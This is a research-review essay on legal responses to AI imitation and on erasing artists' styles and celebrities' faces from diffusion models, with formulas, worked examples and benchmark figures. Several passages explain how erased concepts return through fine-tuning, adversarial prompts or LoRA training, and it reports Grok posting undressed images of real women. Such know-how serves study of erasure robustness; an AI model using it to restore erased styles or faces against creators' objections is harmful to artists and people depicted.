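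Denmark has taken a similar approach through copyright law. Under its government's 2025 proposal, people could object when somebody publicly shared a realistic digital imitation of their face or voice. The protection would last for 50 years after their death, with exceptions for parody and satire. It would have given the families of Williams and King a right that did not depend on an American state's law or on how OpenAI defined a recent death. But this duty also applies to the shared image, and to platforms when they host it, so a developer could comply without changing its model.

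Regulators dealt more directly with the image generator itself in January 2026, in a dispute over xAI's chatbot, Grok. Users of X, the social network that xAI then owned, had been replying to women's photographs with requests for Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the results in public. Most of these women were not famous, so a list of protected names would have been useless, but xAI could refuse to undress anybody without knowing who they were. It first limited Grok's image editing on X to paying subscribers. In mid-January, X announced that it had stopped Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

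Authorities in several countries acted at the same time, some against Grok and others against X as a platform. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the whole Grok service. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into whether X had met its duties under the Online Safety Act to protect users from illegal content. The European Commission opened another into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to the network.

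California's attorney general went further and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter demanding that it stop both creating and distributing sexual images of people without their consent. A demand to stop creating images applies even if nobody shares them, so it comes closer to requiring changes to the model itself than any of the laws above. But the letter concerned what Grok produced for users, and xAI could try to comply by refusing requests and checking finished images, without changing the model's weights.

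## Erasing an artist from a model's weights

OpenAI answered the complaints about Sora with checks around the model, which did not require changing what the model itself could generate. Since at least 2023, researchers have been trying to change the weights so that a model no longer produces a chosen artist's style. This would matter most for models like Stable Diffusion, because people who run their own copies can switch off any filter that comes with them. The methods often stop an artist's name from triggering the style. But most leave the model able to produce it in other ways, and many degrade other artists' styles as more names are erased.

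### Steering a model away from a name

In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD. It needs the artist's name but none of the artist's pictures. Suppose a developer wants to erase Jorun Aske's style. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model, with weights θ*, and trains a second copy, with weights θ. The aim is to make a picture x less likely the more strongly the original model connects it with her name, c:

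P_θ(x) ∝ P_θ*(x) / P_θ*(c | x)^η

P_θ*(x) is the probability that the original model produces the picture, P_θ*(c | x) is the probability of her name given the picture, and η sets the strength of the erasure. The erasure makes a picture of a night harbour in thick gouache much less likely relative to a picture of an office.

A diffusion model predicts noise rather than probabilities, so Gandikota and colleagues converted this aim into a target for the noise prediction:

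ε_θ(x_t, c, t) ← ε_θ*(x_t, t) − η(ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ*(x_t, t))

The left side is the new model's prediction for a noisy picture x_t at step t when the prompt is Aske's name. On the right side, ε_θ*(x_t, t) is the frozen model's prediction without a prompt, and ε_θ*(x_t, c, t) is its prediction with her name. The difference between these two predictions is her name's contribution, which the target subtracts instead of adding. If the frozen model predicts 0.2 at one point in the picture without a prompt and 0.5 with her name, the name contributes 0.3. With η = 1, the new model should then predict −0.1 for her name. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides, as *FlowErase-RL* (2026) explains.

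The effect grows when someone generates a picture, because the software multiplies the difference between the predictions with and without a prompt, often by 7.5. In the original model, Aske's name would raise the value from 0.2 to 2.45. In a perfectly trained ESD model, it would lower the value to −2.05. So her name pushes the picture away from her style instead of just having no effect.

The developer also has to choose which weights to train. The version for artists, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention layers, where the image network takes in the prompt. When Gandikota and colleagues erased Van Gogh this way, his style disappeared from images whose prompts named him, and other artists' styles stayed nearly intact. ESD-u, which changes the remaining layers, also removed parts of Van Gogh's look from pictures in other artists' styles. To spare other artists, the developer therefore has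 to accept an edit that depends on the artist's name and may not stop prompts that describe the style instead.

Gandikota and colleagues tested ESD-x on four modern artists, including Kelly McKernan, who is suing Stability AI, and on the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. Thirteen people looked at five real works and rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that another picture came from the same artist. The average rating was 3.85 for the artist's real works, 3.21 for Stable Diffusion's imitations and 3.16 for real works by similar artists. After ESD-x, the average for the imitations fell to 1.12. The study was small, but this is a large drop, and it put the imitations far below even the real works by similar artists.

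Increasing η, the strength of the erasure, removes more of the target but also does more damage to other images. Gandikota and colleagues measured this by erasing nudity. At η = 1, ESD-u removed 83 per cent of nude images and cut the accuracy of pictures of ordinary objects by 7 per cent. At η = 10, it removed 92 per cent and cut accuracy by 34 per cent.

### Mapping a name to "art"

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, a method that calculates the new weights directly. It takes less than a minute and can handle many names at once.

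The text encoder turns each name into a list of numbers, c. The cross-attention layers multiply that list by two grids of weights. One helps to decide where in the picture the name matters, and the other decides what it contributes there. UCE replaces each grid, W_old, with a new grid, W. The developer supplies a set E of names to erase and a set P of names to preserve, and picks a harmless word to replace each erased name. In their own example, Gandikota and colleagues map "Kelly Mckernan" to "art". The new grid should minimise

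Σ_(i in E) ‖W c_i − v_i*‖² + Σ_(j in P) ‖W c_j − W_old c_j‖²

where v_i* is the old grid's output for the replacement word. The left-hand sum is small when erased names produce the output for "art", and the right-hand sum is small when preserved names produce the same output as before. This is a least-squares problem, like fitting a line to points, and it has an exact solution:

W = (Σ_(i in E) v_i* c_iᵀ + Σ_(j in P) W_old c_j c_jᵀ) (Σ_(i in E) c_i c_iᵀ + Σ_(j in P) c_j c_jᵀ)⁻¹

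For example, suppose each name has only two numbers, one for gouache and one for pencil. Aske is (1, 0). Berit Holm, an invented artist who uses both, is (1, 1), and "art" is (0.5, 0.5). The old grid passes numbers through unchanged. The developer wants to erase Aske and preserve Holm.

1. In the left-hand bracket, Aske contributes a grid with rows (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0), and Holm one with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). They add up to (1.5, 1) and (1.5, 1).
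2. In the right-hand bracket, Aske contributes (1, 0) and (0, 0), and Holm again contributes (1, 1) and (1, 1). They add up to (2, 1) and (1, 1), and the inverse of that grid has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).
3. Multiplying the results gives a new W with rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5).

The new grid replaces both numbers with their average. Aske's (1, 0) becomes (0.5, 0.5), the same as "art", while Holm's (1, 1) doesn't change. But Tor Lien, an invented pencil artist who was on neither list, also goes from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5), so he loses his style because of somebody else's request.

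Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses 768 numbers instead of two, which leaves more room to move one name without moving the rest. But with so many numbers and only a few names, the right-hand bracket has no inverse. *Empty SPACE* (2026) describes an extra term that makes it invertible and also helps preserve other concepts. Painters whose names have similar numbers can still move together.

### Whether the name has stopped working

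*Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues, March 2026) also tested erasure on McKernan's style. This is a more realistic test than erasing Van Gogh's because McKernan is alive and has objected. The researchers asked GPT-5, OpenAI's language model, to identify the style of the generated pictures. It named McKernan's style 80 per cent of the time for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 80 per cent after UCE and 81 per cent after ESD-x. The researchers' own method, which acts mainly while the model generates a picture, lowered the rate to 55 per cent.

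This is hard to reconcile with the finding that 13 people saw almost nothing of the erased artists after ESD-x. Results for Van Gogh conflict in the same way. A classifier that had to choose among 129 styles identified his in 2 per cent of pictures after ESD, while GPT-5's recognition rate was 75 per cent after ESD-x. GPT-5 may detect a weaker resemblance, or it may guess a famous name for anything painterly. Its rates also rose to 100 per cent for both artists after ESD-u, which is strange because ESD-u removes more of a style, so I would not rely much on its exact figures. Still, before accepting that the style was gone, McKernan could reasonably ask which measure a developer had used.

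### Whether the style is still in the weights

In *VisualErase* (2026), Xiang, Zhang and colleagues ran seven tests that try to recover Van Gogh's style from versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which eight earlier methods had erased it. For each method, at least one test recovered the style in 46 to 88 per cent of cases. With ESD, his name alone produced a recognisable Van Gogh 2 per cent of the time, but the most successful test recovered the style 60 per cent of the time. These results contradict Gandikota and colleagues' 2023 claim that users could not get around ESD even with access to the weights.

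Xiang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing the link between an artist's name and style from the model's ability to produce that style. Most erasure methods redirect the name. The image network can still turn a half-finished picture into one in Van Gogh's style if something other than his name starts it toward that style.

They therefore tried to change the visual ability. For Van Gogh they took 100 pictures in his style and used an image editor to make ten realistic versions of each, with the same scene and layout. They then trained the model to turn a noisy version of the painting into the realistic picture. If z_src is the compressed painting and z_ref is its realistic counterpart, the noisy painting at step t is z_t = α_t z_src + σ_t ε, where α_t and σ_t set the amounts of picture and noise. The model learns to predict

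(z_t − α_t z_ref) / σ_t

which is the noise that would be there if the realistic picture lay underneath. If the two pictures were identical, this would equal the real noise ε, and training would be ordinary.

Xiang and colleagues train the model towards this target both with the original prompt and with no prompt. To limit the damage, they also train it to treat the realistic pictures as the original model did. The classifier recognised Van Gogh in 76 per cent of images before the edit and in none afterwards. All seven recovery tests also scored zero, and the quality of other pictures hardly changed. Training took 14.2 minutes on one H100, a data-centre chip.

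The best evidence for this explanation comes from an experiment that tested parts of the method separately. When the model was trained only with the prompt, one recovery test still succeeded 66 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 2 per cent when the model was trained only without the prompt, and to zero when it was trained both ways. Much of the model's remaining ability therefore did not depend on the words in the prompt.

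The method did nearly as well on a face. It reduced recognition of the singer Taylor Swift from 100 per cent to zero under ordinary prompts, and no recovery test raised it above 8 per cent. STEREO, a strong earlier method, also reached zero under ordinary prompts, but one test recovered her face 94 per cent of the time. While preparing this experiment, Xiang and colleagues asked a GPT-based image service to replace Swift's face in a photograph, but it refused under a rule meant to protect public figures.

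The zeros for Van Gogh are impressive but don't prove that his style is gone. At least one of the recovery tests used 50 cases, and zero out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 6 per cent. None of the seven tests trained the model further on other pictures, which can bring back an erased concept (known as concept resurgence). More fundamentally, VisualErase trains a model to steer away from pictures that look like a Van Gogh, and doing this reliably may require the weights to retain some representation of his style.

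An edit that only breaks the link between an artist's name and their style might be enough for many artists. Greg Rutkowski's complaint concerned tens of thousands of prompts that included his name, and such an edit would have kept most of the resulting pictures from imitating his style. It would not stop someone determined to imitate him who had the model on their own computer.

### Removing data and suppressing outputs

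Even perfect erasure would not undo the training. Gandikota and colleagues distinguish their problem from machine unlearning, which aims to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on particular examples. Unlearning assumes that a developer can identify those examples, but a model may have learned a style from a large, unknown set of pictures. ESD suppresses a kind of output regardless of which pictures the model learned it from, so it does not need to find Aske's paintings in the training data.

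A developer can meet either of these goals without meeting the other. A model retrained without Aske's paintings can still learn her style from other people's imitations. If the developer instead keeps the old model and erases her name, the new outputs may look nothing like her work, but the developer still copied her paintings and used them to help train the model to depict a harbour at night.

Stability AI tried to filter nudity out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0. Gandikota and colleagues gave several models the same 4,703 prompts and counted pictures with exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 and version 2.0 produced 417, about half as many. ESD reduced the count for version 1.4 to 134, although that model had trained on the unfiltered images. Suppressing certain pictures can therefore work better than removing data. The filter may have missed many images, and the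 two versions differ in other ways too, but a developer's promise to remove an artist's data clearly doesn't guarantee that the style will disappear.

The right remedy therefore depends on the artist's complaint. If Aske objects that a company used her paintings without permission, erasure is a poor remedy even when it works. She needs the paintings removed from the training data, and probably a new model. If she objects to cheap imitations, she needs the developer to suppress those outputs, and the method matters less to her.

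### Damage to other artists

The loss Tor Lien suffered in the small example also happens in real models. Shi and colleagues measured it with flowers and dogs, which are easier to classify than painters. They erased one flower, the alpine sea holly, and checked whether the model could still draw 33 others. It drew 62 per cent of the others recognisably after UCE and 70 per cent after ESD-x. When they erased ten flowers at once, the figures fell to 23 and 35 per cent. Their own method preserved 92 per cent, but it left the erased flowers recognisable 24 per cent of the time.

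A single edit seems to damage artists' styles less, at least by GPT-5's judgement. In the McKernan experiment, its accuracy on other artists was 83 per cent before any edit, 81 per cent after UCE and 69 per cent after ESD-x. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), a benchmark for this kind of damage, also found that erasure methods fall short in preserving concepts they were not meant to remove.

The damage grows as a developer erases more artists. The UCE paper tested this on a list of 1,000 artists, erasing some and preserving the rest. It measured overall image quality with FID, which compares sets of generated pictures with real photographs. Lower scores are better. The unedited model scored 14.5. The score was 15.1 after UCE erased 100 artists, 72.4 after 500 and 85.5 after 1,000. By then the model was also much worse at following prompts unrelated to art. Gandikota and colleagues suspect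 that a model needs a critical mass of artists to keep generating pictures well.

Other researchers put the breaking point much earlier. *Semantic Surgery* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods on the task of erasing 100 artists while keeping 100 others. It takes the rival methods' figures from the paper on MACE, which trains small LoRA adapters for the unwanted concepts and then merges them into the model by calculation. The artist scores measure how well a picture matches a prompt for that artist's style.

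| Method | Erased artists (lower is better) | Kept artists (higher is better) | FID on ordinary prompts (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 29.63 | 28.90 | 14.04 |
| ESD-x | 20.89 | 21.21 | 15.19 |
| UCE | 21.35 | 26.32 | 77.72 |
| MACE | 22.59 | 28.58 | 12.71 |
| Semantic Surgery | 20.75 | 28.84 | 14.04 |

ESD-x damaged the styles of the 100 artists it should have kept almost as much as those of the 100 it was erasing. UCE preserved the kept styles better but badly degraded ordinary pictures, with an FID of 77.7, whereas the UCE paper reported 15.1 for the same number of artists. The UCE paper protected 900 other artists, which may explain part of the gap, but the figures don't confirm this. A developer would have to test the method on its own model and list of artists to preserve.

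Semantic Surgery did best, but it doesn't edit the weights. It changes the numbers that represent the prompt before they reach the image network:

e′ = e − ρ(e_erase − e_neutral)

Here e represents the whole prompt, e_erase the unwanted artist and e_neutral an empty prompt, while ρ estimates how strongly the artist is present in the prompt. If none of the 100 artists seems present, the method changes nothing, which probably explains why the scores on ordinary prompts match the unedited model's exactly. The method works somewhat like a name refusal, but it returns a picture instead of a message. It is also more flexible because it can react to prompts that resemble a name without containing it. However, anyone with the model file can run the model without this step.

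The scores in the table come from CLIP, which is poor at telling similar styles apart. They show that pictures in the kept artists' styles still match their prompts about as well as before, but a painter might notice losses that CLIP doesn't detect.

### Newer models

All the tests of named artists so far used Stable Diffusion 1.4, which Stability AI released in 2022, and many of them concentrated on Van Gogh. Every classifier recognizes his style, which makes him convenient to test, but he died in 1890, so his case differs from that of a living artist who objects. An artist like Aske, with a few hundred pictures online, might be easier to erase because the model has learned her style less well, or harder because the software has less to target.

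Kumar and colleagues tested erasure on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1, which are larger than older Stable Diffusion models and built differently. The usual benchmark's classifier, trained on pictures from one of those older models, recognised the style of only 2 to 4 per cent of the newer models' images, so the researchers used a general vision model instead. Two human raters agreed on the style of 89 sample pictures, and the vision model gave the same answer for 84 of them.

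They report that their method removes styles in 69.6 per cent of images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 88.6 per cent from FLUX. But the unedited FLUX model showed the requested style in only 31.8 per cent of images, so an edit that did nothing would have scored about 68 per cent. The method reduced the share of images showing the style from 31.8 to 11.4 per cent on FLUX, and from 62.1 to 30.4 per cent on Stable Diffusion 3.5. By the same calculation, UCE did not reduce the share on FLUX, where about 33 per cent of images still showed the style.

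The ten styles were mostly genres and textures such as cartoon, watercolour and bricks, and Van Gogh was the only individual painter on the main list. The method removed 53 per cent of the styles missing from the prompts used to prepare it, compared with 71 per cent of the styles included in them. An obscure artist's style would probably be missing from those prompts unless the developer added her name.

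### Erasing 4,700 names

The litigation over Midjourney involves a list of about 4,700 artists. If VisualErase took 14.2 minutes per artist, erasing all of them on one H100 would take about 1,110 hours, or 46 days. That is little computing time for a large AI company, but this estimate leaves out most of the work involved.

The 14.2 minutes do not include preparing the pictures. With as many pictures per artist as were used for Van Gogh, the developer would need 470,000 images in the artists' styles and 4.7 million edited versions of them. It would also have to test each erasure, including under the other names an artist goes by. Splitting the work across more chips would produce separate models, each missing one artist, which the developer would then have to combine. Erasing the artists one after another in a single model avoids that problem, but a later edit might weaken an earlier one.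 Xiang and colleagues did not test more than one artist at a time.

Faster methods make the computing time trivial. Kumar and colleagues need about 100 minutes to prepare Stable Diffusion 3.5 and then less than a second for each name, so 4,700 names would take around two and a half hours. But they removed at most ten names from one model, and their results declined gradually even over those ten. UCE is just as fast, but it had ruined the model by 500 names. The main obstacle is therefore keeping the model useful. Some researchers are working at this scale, and *Mosaic* (2026) cites a paper on erasing thousands of concepts.

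None of the companies in the earlier cases described erasure as its answer to an artist's request. Stability AI changed its text encoder for other stated reasons, while DeviantArt and OpenAI blocked words in prompts. Companies could use erasure without announcing it, and outsiders would find it hard to distinguish from a filtered training set. A company that keeps its model private has little reason to use it, since refusing prompts that name the artist is easier. Developers who publish their weights have more to gain because users can't simply switch the edit off, but they would have to make the edit before releasing the model.

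## Two experiments on removed faces and styles that return

Once a developer publishes an edited model, it loses control of the weights. Many users train a downloaded model further so it can draw their dog or their company's product, and most have no interest in the people or artists the developer removed. Researchers at MIT found that this ordinary training can bring removed faces back. In a second experiment, researchers started with a model trained on almost no art and added individual artists' styles, using 50 or fewer paintings for each.

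### Celebrities who came back

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) used seven methods to erase 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned each edited model for 1,000 steps on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, including Amy Winehouse, George Takei and Jimmy Carter. Before and after this training, they generated pictures of the erased celebrities and ran a face recogniser on them. The recogniser identifies the right celebrity in more than 99 per cent of pictures from the unedited model.

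They ran a similar test with Iron Man, erasing him and then training the model on nine other characters such as Gandalf, Simba and SpongeBob SquarePants. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which software recognised the erased person or character.

| Method | Celebrities, before fine-tuning | Celebrities, after | Iron Man, before | Iron Man, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 | 95.0 | 0 | 10.0 |
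| SDD | 55.6 | 96.5 | 0 | 10.0 |
| SalUn | 36.3 | 93.9 | 0 | 10.0 |
| SHS | 7.5 | 89.3 | 0 | 13.3 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 69.3 | 0 | 36.7 |
| MACE | 4.2 | 39.1 | 10.0 | 26.7 |
| UCE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The fine-tuning undid nearly all of ESD's erasure. SDD and SalUn had not removed the celebrities very well to begin with, so their high final scores are less surprising. EraseDiff is the most worrying case, because it had a perfect score before the fine-tuning and still lost more than two-thirds of the erasure. A developer who tested that model on the day of release would have seen no sign that this could happen.

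Suriyakumar and colleagues call this "concept resurgence". They did not choose the ten new celebrities to undo the erasure, and much less training can also undo it. After they used MACE to erase ten celebrities, some of the faces began to return within 20 training steps. With ESD, resurgence got worse as they erased more people, which is a problem for a developer with many removal requests. The number of people erased made no clear difference for the other six methods.

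The effect may have been stronger because the 250 training pictures were generated images. If they came from the unedited Stable Diffusion, training on them may have pulled the edited model back towards its original state more than real photographs would have.

Iron Man returned less often than the celebrities, and his figures are noisier. MACE's 26.7 per cent has a margin of about 17 points, so its rise could be due to chance, but EraseDiff's margin is only about 3 points. The researchers tested a single character because erasing more than one badly damaged the model's ability to draw the others. They also tried three methods on the newer Stable Diffusion 2.1, where Iron Man returned only with SDD, in about 17 per cent of pictures. Celebrities returned in that model much as before, with ESD's figure rising from 29 to 93 per cent.

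Erased objects can return even when the new training pictures don't look much like them. In another test, the researchers erased cars, ships and birds and then trained the models on subjects such as trout, bees, roses and lobsters. Recognition of the erased objects rose from 19 to 99 per cent with ESD and from almost zero to over 99 per cent with EraseDiff, but it stayed below 5 per cent with MACE and UCE. In fewer than 1 per cent of 2,000 prompts, a model drew an erased object that nobody had asked for, such as a car in response to a prompt for an airplane.

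Users who fine-tune such a model may not realise that it can draw the erased people again. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask whether the developer or the user is then responsible, but do not answer.

### Why training on other faces brings one back

Many of the weights that a model uses to draw the actor Andrew Garfield, one of the erased celebrities, also draw other faces, and many that respond to his name respond to other names. Erasing 100 celebrities with ESD in effect trains the model not to produce a famous person's face when given their name. Training on Winehouse and Takei then rewards the model for producing the face that matches the name. Because the same weights handle both groups of names, the second round of training probably undoes much of the first.

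Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed this overlap mathematically in a much simpler model, which predicts the noise by multiplying the noisy picture by a single grid of weights. A picture in this model is a long list of numbers, and a concept corresponds to certain directions in the space of those lists. A successful erasure leaves no weights in the concept's directions. Later training pushes the weights in directions that depend on the new pictures, and some of that push falls in the erased directions:

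push in the erased directions ≥ 2 √(1 − α_t) √γ

Here 1 − α_t is the amount of noise at step t, on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap, γ, is 0 if the new directions are at right angles to the erased ones and 1 if they coincide. For example, if there is one new direction and one erased direction, 60 degrees apart, then √γ is the cosine of that angle, 0.5. If the amount of noise is 0.36, its square root is 0.6, and the push is at least 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6.

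With thousands of numbers in each picture, two sets of faces will hardly ever be at exact right angles, so some push is almost unavoidable. Even a small push can move the weights far if the new pictures vary little in the erased direction, because training then does little to resist the change.

This analysis supports the general idea, but real image networks are not linear. It also shows only that the weights move in the erased directions, which doesn't guarantee that they move back to where they were. The experiments are better evidence that the faces return.

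The researchers suspect that UCE's removals lasted because the method redirects each name by direct calculation instead of training. They tested it harder than the other methods. When training a LoRA adapter restored none of the removed faces, they retrained all of the model's weights, and recognition still reached only 0.4 per cent.

A badly damaged model would also score close to zero, and UCE can seriously damage a model when it erases 100 artists. But UCE resisted equally well after erasing only five or ten celebrities, which should have done much less damage, so its resistance seems real.

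However, that resistance is useful only if the edit worked in the first place. When Suriyakumar and colleagues used UCE against violent, hateful and similar content, 65 per cent of the test pictures were still unsafe before fine-tuning and 67 per cent afterwards. The result was stable because UCE had removed so little. An artist would benefit from asking for scores both at release and after further training.

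### Van Gogh after further training

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested celebrities, a fictional character, objects and unsafe content, but no artists' styles. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to erase Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then trained each edited model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog, as a pet owner might, separately using three common techniques, LoRA, DreamBooth and Custom Diffusion. They prompted the trained models with titles such as "The Siesta by Vincent van Gogh" and used a classifier to check the images for his style.

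The Van Gogh style came back only slightly. With ESD, it appeared in 2 per cent of pictures before the dog training and in 6 to 10 per cent afterwards, depending on the technique. With UCE, it appeared in 2 per cent before and 2 to 6 per cent afterwards. All the scores are multiples of 2 per cent, which suggests 50 pictures per test. If so, the number of ESD pictures in Van Gogh's style rose from one to between three and five.

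Prompts designed to get around the erasure worked more often in one case, an attack on the ESD model that succeeded 58 per cent of the time after DreamBooth training, up from 26 per cent. After the other two techniques, the same attack succeeded only 28 and 32 per cent of the time.

These results don't establish that styles are safer than faces. Portraits of ten celebrities resemble portraits of 100 others far more than four photographs of a dog resemble a Van Gogh, and the dog training was also five times shorter. For Jorun Aske, the invented painter of night harbours, a closer equivalent would be to erase her style and then train the model on ten other painters, which Li and colleagues did not try. After this kind of training, which many hobbyists do, her style would probably return more often than Van Gogh's did.

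Li and colleagues also propose a more durable method, SHACE. It works on attention heads, small units in the layers where the image network takes in the prompt. Later training changes some heads much less than others. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged and edits elsewhere, so that later training is less likely to disturb the erasure.

After the dog training, Van Gogh's style appeared in 0 to 6 per cent of the SHACE model's pictures. UCE did about as well on plain prompts, but SHACE resisted the adversarial prompts better. The researchers also tried erasing guns. On plain prompts, protecting 30 randomly chosen heads worked as well as protecting the steadiest ones. Choosing the steadiest heads helped against only one kind of adversarial prompt, which succeeded 16 per cent of the time, compared with 42 per cent when the heads were chosen at random.

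SHACE, like other methods that edit weights, does not guarantee that a style will stay erased if somebody trains the model on that style. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) describes a test of this. The researchers took versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from which six methods had erased Van Gogh, and trained a small LoRA adapter on each for 100 steps. With ESD, UCE and two other methods, the style then returned in 81.5 to 98.5 per cent of pictures. UCE's resistance to unrelated training did not prevent this.

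The strongest method, AdvUnlearn, still kept the style out of 72.5 per cent of pictures, but a determined user could train for longer. With CeFlune, that share fell from 99 per cent to zero. The paper suggests that easy restoration may be useful when the requirement to erase a concept changes, for example if an artist later agrees to a licence, but an artist who still refuses would see it as a defect.

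The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated all 2,000 pictures in the training set. The adapter used one per step, so it trained on at most 100 of them. If an older public model can imitate Aske, a user could have it generate training pictures and use them to restore her style to a newer, edited model without collecting any of her paintings.

### Styles learned from a few paintings

An edited model may still contain traces of the erased style, which could make the style easier to restore. In *Opt-In Art*, Ren and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from their model trained on photographs. They had filtered out art by removing images whose captions mentioned it, then using CLIP to find and remove others that looked like art. A hand check of 10,000 of the remaining images found 71 (about 0.7 per cent) that still contained some kind of art, compared with 315 in a sample from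 before the filtering. Most of the 71 were photographs of sculptures, logos and installations. At that rate, the full set of 9.11 million images would include about 65,000 containing some art.

They then trained the adapters for their 17 artists on an average of 22 paintings each. The training minimised the sum of two errors:

‖ε′(x_t, c*, t) − ε‖² + 50 ‖ε′(x_t, c, t) − ε_θ(x_t, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise added to the painting, ε′ is the noise predicted with the adapter, and ε_θ is the noise predicted without it. The caption c describes what the painting shows, and c* adds a phrase that stands for the artist's style. The first error is small when the model can reproduce the painting's style in response to that phrase. The second is small when the adapter doesn't change predictions for captions without the phrase, so the model can still produce ordinary photographs.

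Pictures made with the adapters averaged 0.34 on the CSD style score, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 when prompted with the artist's name. CSD's cut-off scores are unreliable, so the gap between the two averages is more informative than either average alone. Stable Diffusion was better at depicting what the prompt asked for, scoring 0.26 to the adapters' 0.21.

The 76.2 per cent preference for the adapters over Stable Diffusion comes from a user study on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The 42 participants looked at three pictures by an artist and chose which of two other images matched the style better. They gave 2,242 usable responses across all the study's comparisons.

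The comparison with Stable Diffusion was not quite fair, because the adapters had been trained on selected paintings while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. A second comparison better tests whether the underlying model needs art. Ren and colleagues also trained adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used both sets to redraw existing pictures in an artist's style. Participants liked the results about equally, although one underlying model had been trained on many millions of artworks and the other on hardly any.

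The adapters did clearly worse than StyleAligned, a method that applies a reference picture's style to new ones without further training. On Stable Diffusion, StyleAligned had a style score of 0.47, and participants preferred the adapters only 31.5 per cent of the time. But its score fell to 0.22 on the model trained on photographs. Earlier exposure to art therefore still helps a lot when the user doesn't train the model. The adapters' pictures were also hard to mistake for originals. Participants chose them over real paintings only 17.5 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent for Stable Diffusion prompted with the artist's name.

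Ren and colleagues estimated which training images had most influenced particular outputs, to find out where the styles came from. For a picture in Picasso's style, the five images ranked highest were all paintings from the adapter's training set. For pictures in the styles of Matisse and Roy Lichtenstein, the highest-ranked images were photographs. Photographers also make choices about light and composition, so some of what people recognise as painting style may already be present in photographs.

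The experiment concerns users who have a set of suitable paintings and are willing to train an adapter. Ren and colleagues selected works with consistent colours and brushwork, so an artist who changes style every few years might be harder to copy from twenty pictures.

### How many pictures a name needs

Most people who imitate an artist type the artist's name, which works only if the model's original training data included enough of the artist's pictures. Verma, Rassin and colleagues call this minimum number the imitation threshold. In *How Many Images Does It Take?* (2025), they revised their 2024 estimates upwards and added LDM, an older model trained on 400 million images.

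| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDM | 626 | 449 | 416 | 412 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | 399 | 284 | 304 | 208 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 371 | 302 | 302 | 212 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 617 | 385 | 330 | 292 |

For classical artists in Stable Diffusion 1.1, the estimate rose from 112 to 304 images because the researchers changed their method; the model and its training images were the same. They now compared each generated picture with the ten most similar training images instead of all of them, and averaged the threshold over 1,000 random selections of artists. The new estimate still typically varied by about 56 images from one selection to another.

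Both versions also report that an art expert's judgements agreed with the threshold for 19 of 20 styles, so those judgements do not show which estimate was better. The safest conclusion is that a name usually needs hundreds of pictures, rather than dozens or thousands.

It also matters whether the person appears alone in the pictures. The training data included 706 images of a woman named Cacee Cobb, well above the threshold, but she was alone in only six of them and the model imitated her poorly. Politicians appear alone about twice as often as celebrities, which may be why the model can imitate them from fewer pictures.

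Stable Diffusion 2.1 needed more pictures than version 1.5 in every category. Verma and colleagues suspect this is because it uses a different text encoder, which is also the most likely reason that Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working.

They checked their method by fine-tuning a model on subjects it had never seen, and found that it needed about 250 images of each, which they compare with an estimate of 234 for the same model before fine-tuning. But 234 was the 2024 figure for politicians in the early versions of Stable Diffusion, and the figure in the new table is 284 or 302. The check still supports the general range, though less precisely than they suggest.

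A model needs hundreds of pictures during its original training, while Ren and colleagues managed with 9 to 50 by training an adapter. In the original training, an artist's pictures are scattered among hundreds of millions of others, and the model has to connect them with a name in captions of uneven quality. An adapter trains on the same few paintings over and over, with consistent captions and nothing else to learn. Verma and colleagues say that their thresholds apply to the original training and that repeated training on a small set may have different ones.

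Verma and colleagues suggest that the thresholds could help courts and developers, since a model probably can't imitate an artist who has fewer pictures in the training set than the threshold. The thresholds might serve as rough evidence in a dispute about prompts that use an artist's name. If the training set had 30 of Aske's pictures, a user who typed her name would probably not get her style. If it had 250, the answer would depend on the model, because 250 is above the estimate for modern artists in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and below the one for 2.1. But each threshold is an average for a group of artists, and the researchers warn that it can't be used to find the number for an individual artist.

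### Art tools built on consent

Ren and colleagues also draw a more hopeful conclusion from their experiment. If a model can learn a style from photographs and a couple of dozen paintings, developers don't need to collect millions of artworks. They could train a general model without them, then add the styles of artists who agree. The researchers did this on a small scale with the work of the artist Alan Kenny, who gave them permission.

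A company could build a commercial service in the same way. Aske might supply twenty paintings and let the company offer her style for book covers in return for a share of the fees. If the company kept her adapter on its own servers, it could switch the adapter off when the licence ended, without retraining the main model or damaging anyone else's style. This would be far easier than erasing her style from a model that had learned it along with everything else.

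Such a service would have disadvantages. The photographers would also have to agree if the whole model were to rest on consent, and there are millions of photographs. Customers might prefer a competitor's model trained on art, just as participants in the study preferred the art-trained model when it ran StyleAligned. An artist would also have to trust the company to keep the adapter private, since anyone with a copy could keep using it.

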